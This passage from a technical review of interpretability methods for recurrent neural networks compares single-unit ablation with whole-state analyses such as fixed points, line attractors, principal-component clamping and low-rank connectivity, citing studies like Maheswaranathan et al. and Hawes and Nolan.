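- step-perception units, whose activity jumps near the equal mixture and follows the taste even when the choice is wrong;
- step-choice units, whose activity also jumps but follows the choice;
- other units, which fit none of these patterns in any bin.

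Silencing all the linear units, by fixing their activity at zero, significantly lowered accuracy, as did silencing either kind of step unit. Silencing the "other" units, which make up 56.8% of all units, did not significantly change accuracy, the relation between mixture and choice, or the main patterns of activity. The number of units removed therefore does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. Among the units modelled on real neurons, silencing the linear ones lowered accuracy even though there were only 194 across all 23 networks, while silencing 353 "other" units did not.

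This is better evidence for selecting units by their responses than the earlier studies of speed and amplitude provide. The selected units here clearly mattered more than the rest, whereas the ten slowest units in a language model mattered less than randomly chosen ones. One difference is that the selection here uses how a unit's activity relates to the task variables, not just how much or how fast the activity changes.

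The contrast may be between units that distinguish the stimuli and units that mostly don't, rather than between linear or step responses and other shapes. Only 9.4% of the "other" units responded differently to mainly sweet and mainly salty mixtures soon after tasting. Some of the "other" units may be silent throughout, since a unit in these networks has zero activity whenever its total input is negative, and silencing those units would do nothing. A stricter control would use units that are equally active and distinguish the mixtures equally well, but have a different response shape.

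The three selected groups also overlap a lot. They contain 885, 987 and 943 units, a total of 2,815, but only 1,589 of these are distinct, so each unit belongs to about 1.8 groups on average. Silencing the "linear" units therefore also silences many step-perception units, which makes it less surprising that removing either group had similar effects.

To separate the roles better, Lang and colleagues silenced units only during the first 1.2 seconds after tasting or the last 1.2 seconds before the decision. They selected units based on how the units responded in that period.

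| Units silenced | Accuracy, early silencing | Accuracy, late silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | fell | no significant change |
| Step-perception | no significant change | fell |
| Step-choice | no significant change | fell |

Silencing linear units late weakened the activity pattern that represents the choice, even though accuracy did not fall significantly. But the early and late groups do not contain the same units, so the table does not separate when a unit matters from which units have a given response at that time.

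*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) controls its comparisons more tightly. The runs in each comparison started from the same state and used the same random noise, so any difference between them came from the intervention. The networks imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states. Silencing either the "kick neurons" or the groups of neurons that drive them stopped the switches, while silencing control neurons outside those groups did not. Doubling the drive made the activity overshoot its target.

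### Ablation in short windows

Silencing a unit for part of a sequence can show when the output depends on it, but the result can change with the length of the window. For example, two tanh units that each feed themselves and each other with a weight of 1 can hold the value 0.96 indefinitely without input, because tanh(2 × 0.96) is again 0.96. If one unit is set to zero for a single step, both are at 0.74 one step later and back at 0.96 three steps after that. If it stays at zero, the other unit falls to 0.35 within ten steps and continues towards zero. A one-step window would therefore suggest that the unit is unnecessary for the memory, even though the memory fades when the unit stays silenced.

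*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines ablation in windows with local linearisation, which replaces the network near its current state by a linear one. The central quantity is the Jacobian, a table of how much each unit's next value changes with each unit's present value. For a simple tanh network, its entries are

J_ij(t) = ( 1 − h_i(t)² ) W_ij.

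The slope of tanh changes with the receiving unit's state, so the same connection can be strong at one step and nearly ineffective at another. A map of the weights would not show this. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps estimates influence over a longer interval, but the estimate holds only for small changes. Ablation tests the effect of a large one.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, an earlier abstract with nearly the same method, describes a task where the network must store a value and change it only in certain contexts. During a change of context, the units that held the value stayed the same, while the connections among a separate group of gating units shifted. A ranking averaged over the whole task would have merged the two roles.

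A Jacobian can also miss connections that the network uses at other times. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) studies a network that receives a signal at every second step and only noise in between, when the Jacobian can be zero. The paper therefore also follows the weights along paths of different lengths. An input that arrives two steps before the output has to pass through the recurrent weights twice, so paths of that length show how the network can carry it forward, whatever the input is.

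### Networks with a known mechanism

Most checks of a ranking compare it with another score, such as the damage from ablation, which may have errors of its own. A network whose mechanism is known in advance allows an independent check. A researcher who sets the weights by hand knows which units store the information, which are spare copies and which do nothing, and can count how many a method ranks correctly.

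Single ablation has already failed a test of this kind outside neural networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe how Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which games it could still start. Some transistors seemed to be needed only for certain games. But transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, and Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading". The ablations correctly showed which games failed to start without each transistor, but it was a mistake to infer the transistor's role from those failures.

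The method with short windows has the most direct test on recurrent networks. Its 2025 version recovered the units behind three kinds of activity in a ring attractor, a network in which a bump of activity can stay at one position on a ring, move around the ring or jump between positions. The second task required inferring the hidden state of a random process, and the state could be decoded as well from the selected units as from the full network. The 2026 abstract reports "high precision" on tasks with known mechanisms and better robustness than selecting units by correlation, but it gives no figures.

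Precision is the share of selected units that belong to the mechanism. It has to be reported with recall, the share of the mechanism's units that the method finds. If the mechanism has 20 units and a method selects five of them and no others, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 25%. Matching the full network's performance also doesn't show that a method has found every unit in the mechanism. In the first example of this section, unit A alone performs as well as A and B together, so a method could leave out B and still match the full network.

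It also matters whether the researcher knows the weights or only the best solution to the task. A trained network may have found a different solution, or may have spread the expected one over many units. The correct answer may then not be a list of units. In an informal comment on the forum LessWrong, Keane describes a small network that finds the second-largest number in its input. In this account, which Keane calls partly hand-waving, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the readout converts the hidden state's angle into a position in the input. The angle depends on several units at once, so even a complete account of the mechanism might give no reason to rank one unit above another.

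## Analyses of the whole hidden state

The values of a network's n units at one step are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Each input moves the point, and a sequence of inputs traces a path. Researchers can study where the path goes and where it comes to rest without deciding which units matter. The path may be simple even when every unit is confusing on its own. But this approach also leads to rankings, because some directions in the space matter more than others.

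### Components, fixed points and line attractors

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the hidden state varies most. One records the hidden state at many steps, subtracts each unit's mean, and computes the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of units varies together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, ordered by the variance along each. They are perpendicular, and the variances along them add up to the total variance of the units. A unit's entry in a component is called its loading on that component.

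A fixed point is a state h* that the network's update F leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so h* = F(h*, 0). The two tanh units that held the value 0.96 indefinitely were at such a point. They return to it after a small disturbance, so they can store 0.96 or −0.96 but no value in between.

A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. If something pushes the state off the line, it returns, but it stays wherever it is along the line. Its position can therefore store a graded quantity, such as how favourable a review has been so far. Two linear units are enough to build one:

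```
h1(t) = h1(t−1) + h2(t−1)
h2(t) = x(t)
y(t)  = h1(t)
```

The input x(t) is 1 for a favourable word, −1 for an unfavourable one and 0 for a neutral one. After three favourable words, one unfavourable word and one neutral word, the state is (2, 0), and it stays there as long as only neutral words follow. Every state (a, 0) is a fixed point, so the line attractor is the axis of unit 1.

Suppose reviews have 100 words, each favourable or unfavourable at random. The variance of unit 1 averages 49.5 over the steps, the variance of unit 2 is 1, and the two don't covary. The first principal component is therefore the axis of unit 1. It accounts for 98% of the variance, and unit 2 has a loading of zero on it. Yet fixing unit 2 at its mean of zero makes the output zero for every review, because every word reaches unit 1 through unit 2.

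### Sentiment networks that move along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied these tools to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four architectures on each of three datasets and illustrated their results with an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in this LSTM's hidden state over 1,000 test reviews, far more than in an untrained network, although the activities of its individual units look unrelated. In the plane of the first two components, the state began near the middle. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

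To find fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from states that the network visits and searched numerically for nearby states that make

q = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N

as small as possible, where N is the number of units. They accepted states with q below 10⁻⁸. At that threshold a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step, so the accepted states include very slow points as well as exact fixed points. They found about 500 in each network.

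If the network uses a line attractor, four things should be true:

- The fixed points lie along a line that points in the direction of the readout weights.
- Without input, the state quickly reaches a nearby fixed point and then hardly moves.
- Near each fixed point, positive and negative words have effects that a straight boundary can separate.
- The network adds up these effects along the line.

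The first two predictions held approximately when they plotted the fixed points and ran the network without input. For the other two, they replaced the network near each fixed point by a linear one, using its Jacobian. In this approximation, a word x that the network read k steps ago shifts the present state by

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a ( ℓ_aᵀ J_in x ).

J_in converts the word into its immediate effect on the units. Each term of the sum is a mode, or pattern of activity, with its own eigenvalue λ_a. The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the word's effect enters the mode, λ_a^k is the fraction that remains after k steps, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the network stores it. In the two-unit example, the slow mode has λ = 1, ℓ = (1, 1) and r = (1, 0), so a word can enter the mode through either unit but its effect is stored only in unit 1.

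In the LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. After 175 words, the slowest mode retains 84% of a word's effect, and the next two retain about 17%. Positive and negative words had effects of opposite sign on the slowest mode, and neutral words had little effect on it. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, although the simple tanh network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

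Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. They suspect an additional mechanism for phrases such as "not bad", because the gated networks did "a few percentage points better" than a classifier that ignores word order. Their accuracy table shows that advantage only on Yelp, where the gated networks led by 1.7 to 2.5 points. On IMDB, that classifier scored 88.5%, more than any of the networks.

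The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. The line attractor therefore explains the main movement of the state but does not reproduce all of the network's decisions.

### What the line implies for single units

Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that interpreting single units can mislead. They cite earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, which found that interpretable units were no more important to performance than others. They therefore interpret the whole hidden state.

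Their results are strong evidence against judging units by how readable they look, but don't establish that the output depends on all units about equally. A line can run almost parallel to one unit's axis, as in the two-unit example, or its direction can have similar entries for hundreds of units. The study doesn't report how the entries are distributed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also didn't ablate the line by blocking movement along it to see how far accuracy fell, so their evidence for the state-level account comes only from observation and linearisation.

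### Clamping directions in a path-integrating network

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) provides such a test for a different task. The network controls an agent that moves along a track and earns a reward for stopping in a certain zone. On half of the trials, a cue marks when the agent is in the zone. On the other half, the agent must estimate its location by integrating its speed over time (path integration). The speed varies randomly from step to step.

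The main network has 512 units. After training, its hidden states formed a loop when projected onto their first two principal components, and each point on the loop corresponded to a location on the track. A fixed-point analysis found a line attractor that preserved the location while the agent stood still. In a network trained without zero speeds, the state drifted away from the loop when the speed was set to zero, so the line attractor seems to depend on training that includes zero speeds.

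To test which directions the behaviour depends on, Hawes and Nolan convert the hidden state into component values z at every step, change some of them, and convert the result back:

```
z  = Vᵀ ( h − h̄ )
h' = h̄ + V z'
```

The columns of V are the principal components, h̄ is the mean state and z' holds the altered values. The new state h' feeds both the output layers and the next time step. Clamping a component at zero fixes it at its mean, which is mean ablation applied to a direction instead of a unit.

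With only the first four components left free, the network still tracked its location but earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, and more than 35 to do so when the speeds were halved or doubled. Results were similar across 92 successfully trained networks that differed in size, architecture and random start.

Hawes and Nolan also clamped components 1 and 2 at values corresponding to a chosen location. When that location was far from the reward zone, the agent didn't stop anywhere. When it was in or just before the zone, the agent stopped all along the track. The clamping even overrode much of the effect of the cue. This is strong evidence that the network uses these two components to determine where the agent stops.

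### Small variance, large effect

The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. The location was still about as easy to decode from the network's activity, so clamping impaired the network's use of the information rather than removing it. Clamping also left the activity of individual units within its usual range, so the drop in performance is unlikely to be a side effect of abnormal activity. For comparison, Hawes and Nolan increased all recurrent weights by 10%, which pushed activity far outside that range and cut rewards to 12.8%.

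A direction's importance also depends on the test data. Component 3, which encodes speed, seemed unnecessary at the training speeds but mattered at other speeds. There is no result for component 5 because the simulation failed when it was clamped.

High variance in a direction is misleading for the same reason as large amplitude in a unit. Both measure how much activity varies without accounting for how that variation affects the rest of the network. Principal components also depend on the units' arbitrary scales. The rescaling that leaves a linear network's output unchanged also leaves this network's output unchanged, because each unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Multiplying a unit's activity by 10 in this way makes its variance 100 times larger. If the unit previously had the same variance as one other, uncorrelated unit, it now accounts for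 99% of their combined variance, and the first component lies entirely along it.

### Displacement scores and influential units

A researcher who has found the main components might go on to rank units by their loadings on them. To check such rankings, Hawes and Nolan gave each unit a displacement score:

1. Run the network along the whole track with prepared inputs at a constant speed of 1, so that neither random speeds nor the agent's own choices affect the result.
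2. Compute the probability of stopping at each location and note where it is highest.
3. Repeat the run with one unit's output to the recurrent connections fixed at zero, while its connections to the output layers stay intact.
4. Measure how far the location of the highest stopping probability has moved.

If the peak moves from location 98 to location 104, for example, the displacement is 6. The score includes only the unit's effect through the recurrent connections, which a direct contribution leaves out, and not its direct effect on the output layers. The score is also zero for a unit whose removal halves the probability of stopping at every location, because the peak stays in place. Since the speed is constant, a unit that matters only when the speed changes may score too low.

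Loadings predicted displacement poorly. Units with similar loadings, or similar activity along the track, could have markedly different effects on behaviour. When Hawes and Nolan chose units by their displacement scores, silencing fewer than 2% of the units, or scaling their output up or down, was enough to shift the stopping location in a predictable direction. They needed larger groups when they chose units by loading alone.

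The comparison somewhat favours the displacement score, because the units were selected by their effect on stopping and then tested on that same effect. It is still informative, because the score comes from removing one unit at a constant speed, while the test changed several units at once and let the speed vary. Most units contributed to several components, but the influence on behaviour was concentrated in a small number of units, which contradicts the common inference that distributed activity means distributed influence.

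### Which dimensions of the connectivity a task needs

One can also look for the important directions in the recurrent weights instead of the activity. Singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple terms,

W = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Term k measures the hidden state along the direction v_k, multiplies the result by the singular value s_k, and sends it along u_k. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) showed that low-rank connectivity produces low-dimensional activity, and that rank two is enough for a variety of computations.

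Ordinary training doesn't limit the rank of W, but Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, found that the changes it makes to the weights are low-rank. A trained W is thus a full-rank random matrix plus a few learned terms, and its largest singular values may not come from the learned part.

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (NeurIPS 2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only the strongest terms. They trained networks of 100 tanh units on two tasks. In the first, the network had to integrate one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, depending on the context. In the second, it had to produce sine waves of a given frequency. They counted a reduced network as matching the original if its error was at most four times the original's.

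The two example networks needed 88 of the 100 terms for the first task and 86 for the second. Adding terms did not improve performance steadily. With 60 terms, one network chose correctly in one context, but with 61 it gave the same answer for both choices. The extra term changed the dynamics only slightly, but the change came near the start of the trial, when a small difference was enough to send the state to the wrong end.

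Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the next state. Removing a direction a of length 1 from the output side of W gives

Ŵ = W − a aᵀ W.

If r is the vector of unit outputs, this changes the next state by an amount proportional to |aᵀ W r|. The change is largest when a points along W r, the recurrent input to the units at that moment. A direction at right angles to W r has no effect in that state. Combining the results from more than 100 states along the network's average paths gives the "operative dimensions". For the output side, these are in effect the main directions of the recurrent input during the task.

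On average over 20 networks, 15 operative dimensions were enough for the integration task and 29 for the sine waves. Applying the method to the input side of W gave 27 and 41. A ranking by size can therefore work if it measures the weights' effect when the network runs, rather than how large the weights are. The choice of states also matters, because dimensions derived from random states performed much worse. Krause and colleagues caution that their method guarantees the right dynamics only at the states they sampled.

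Hawes and Nolan ordered the terms of their network by singular value and reached a different conclusion. Five of the 512 terms were enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the training speeds, but earning more than 99% required at least 224. At half the training speed, a network with 128 terms earned no rewards on uncued trials.

They traced the errors to the weaker terms. When they changed the speed for a single step, activity in the two strongest terms moved away from the correct location and returned on the next step. When they cut the network to two terms before that next step, the activity didn't return. The weaker terms therefore correct errors that the strongest terms make, which becomes more important at unfamiliar speeds.

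However, the number 224 depends on how they reduced the network. In their clamping experiment, leaving 15 components free replaces W h with W V Vᵀ h plus a constant, where V contains only those 15 components. The matrix W V Vᵀ has rank at most 15, and the network still earned more than 99% of the rewards at the training speeds. So the task doesn't need recurrent weights of rank 224, although it takes that many terms if one chooses them by singular value. Similarly, the networks of Krause and colleagues needed 88 terms by one ranking and 15 by another.

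### Replacing every unit with another of its class

A third possibility, between single units and the whole state, is that the network needs certain kinds of unit but no particular one. In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2021) note that researchers usually either sort neurons into functional populations or study low-dimensional collective activity, and that it was unclear how the two approaches were related.

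*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which the network's rank sets the number of dimensions in which the collective activity moves, and the populations of neurons determine how it moves. A single population strongly restricts the possible dynamics, but with enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

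Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, tested whether a trained network needs such populations. The network receives two stimuli and a context signal that determines which stimulus is relevant, and it must answer "go" or "no go" based on that stimulus. They limited the recurrent weight matrix to rank one, so that W_ij = m_i n_j. A few numbers then describe each unit: m_i, n_i and its input weights from the two stimuli and the two contexts.

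After training, they sorted the units into clusters by these numbers. They then drew a new set of units at random from normal distributions with the same means and covariances as the clusters, and ran the resulting network without further training. It performed poorly with one or two clusters, but with three it came close to the original network's accuracy, even though every unit was new. A ranking of individual units in this network would therefore mostly reflect chance details of one set of weights, although the network does need all three clusters to perform well.

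Two classes, A and B, each pass on one of the stimuli. The context controls them through the slope of the tanh curve. A unit with a total input near 0 has a slope near 1, but a context signal that raises the input to 1.5 reduces the slope to 0.18, so the unit barely reacts to the stimulus. The remaining class showed no more context-dependent gating than a random group of units, so it would rank low by this measure. But Barbosa and colleagues found that it provides the negative feedback the network needs for the "no go" answer.

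The model also predicted that real neurons that pass on a stimulus would be less active before the stimulus in the context where it matters. Barbosa and colleagues sorted 130 neurons from the auditory cortex of rats by their activity before the sound. They found 48 that were less active when location mattered, 36 that were less active when pitch mattered, and 46 with no significant difference. The first two groups gated the sounds more strongly than expected by chance (p = 0.03 and p = 0.004), and the last group did not. This fits the prediction, but the researchers didn't silence any of the neurons, so it doesn't establish that the rats' decisions depend on these groups.

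The resampling test suits networks in which each class has many units. It can't be applied sensibly to a network with one "singular" and one "plural" unit, since a class with one unit has no covariance to estimate. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may need more classes or may depend on precise connections between particular units, which the random draws destroy.

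### When the two levels agree

Explanations based on single units agree with those based on the whole hidden state when the important directions lie close to the axes of a few units. For a direction v of length 1, 1 / Σ v_i⁴ measures roughly how many units the direction involves. It is 1 if v lies along a single unit's axis and n if v has equal entries for all n units. One should compute it for both the left and right eigenvectors. In the two-unit example, it is 1 for the right eigenvector, because only one unit stores the count, and 2 for the left, because a signal can enter the count through either unit.

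In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, intervening on a small group of units, the "kick neurons", affected the whole state as the explanation predicts. Silencing them stopped the switches between hidden states and removed the pairs of eigenvalues that accompany the network's orbiting motion, which is consistent with a return to a single fixed point. Doubling their drive preserved these eigenvalues.

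In the integration networks of Krause and colleagues, a state-level analysis revealed a division of connectivity that they could not see in the weight matrix itself or in the contributions of individual units. Operative dimensions computed from one context performed poorly in the other, so the network used largely separate parts of its connectivity for the two contexts. Dimensions computed from trials with one choice worked fairly well for the other choice, so the two choices shared much of the same connectivity.
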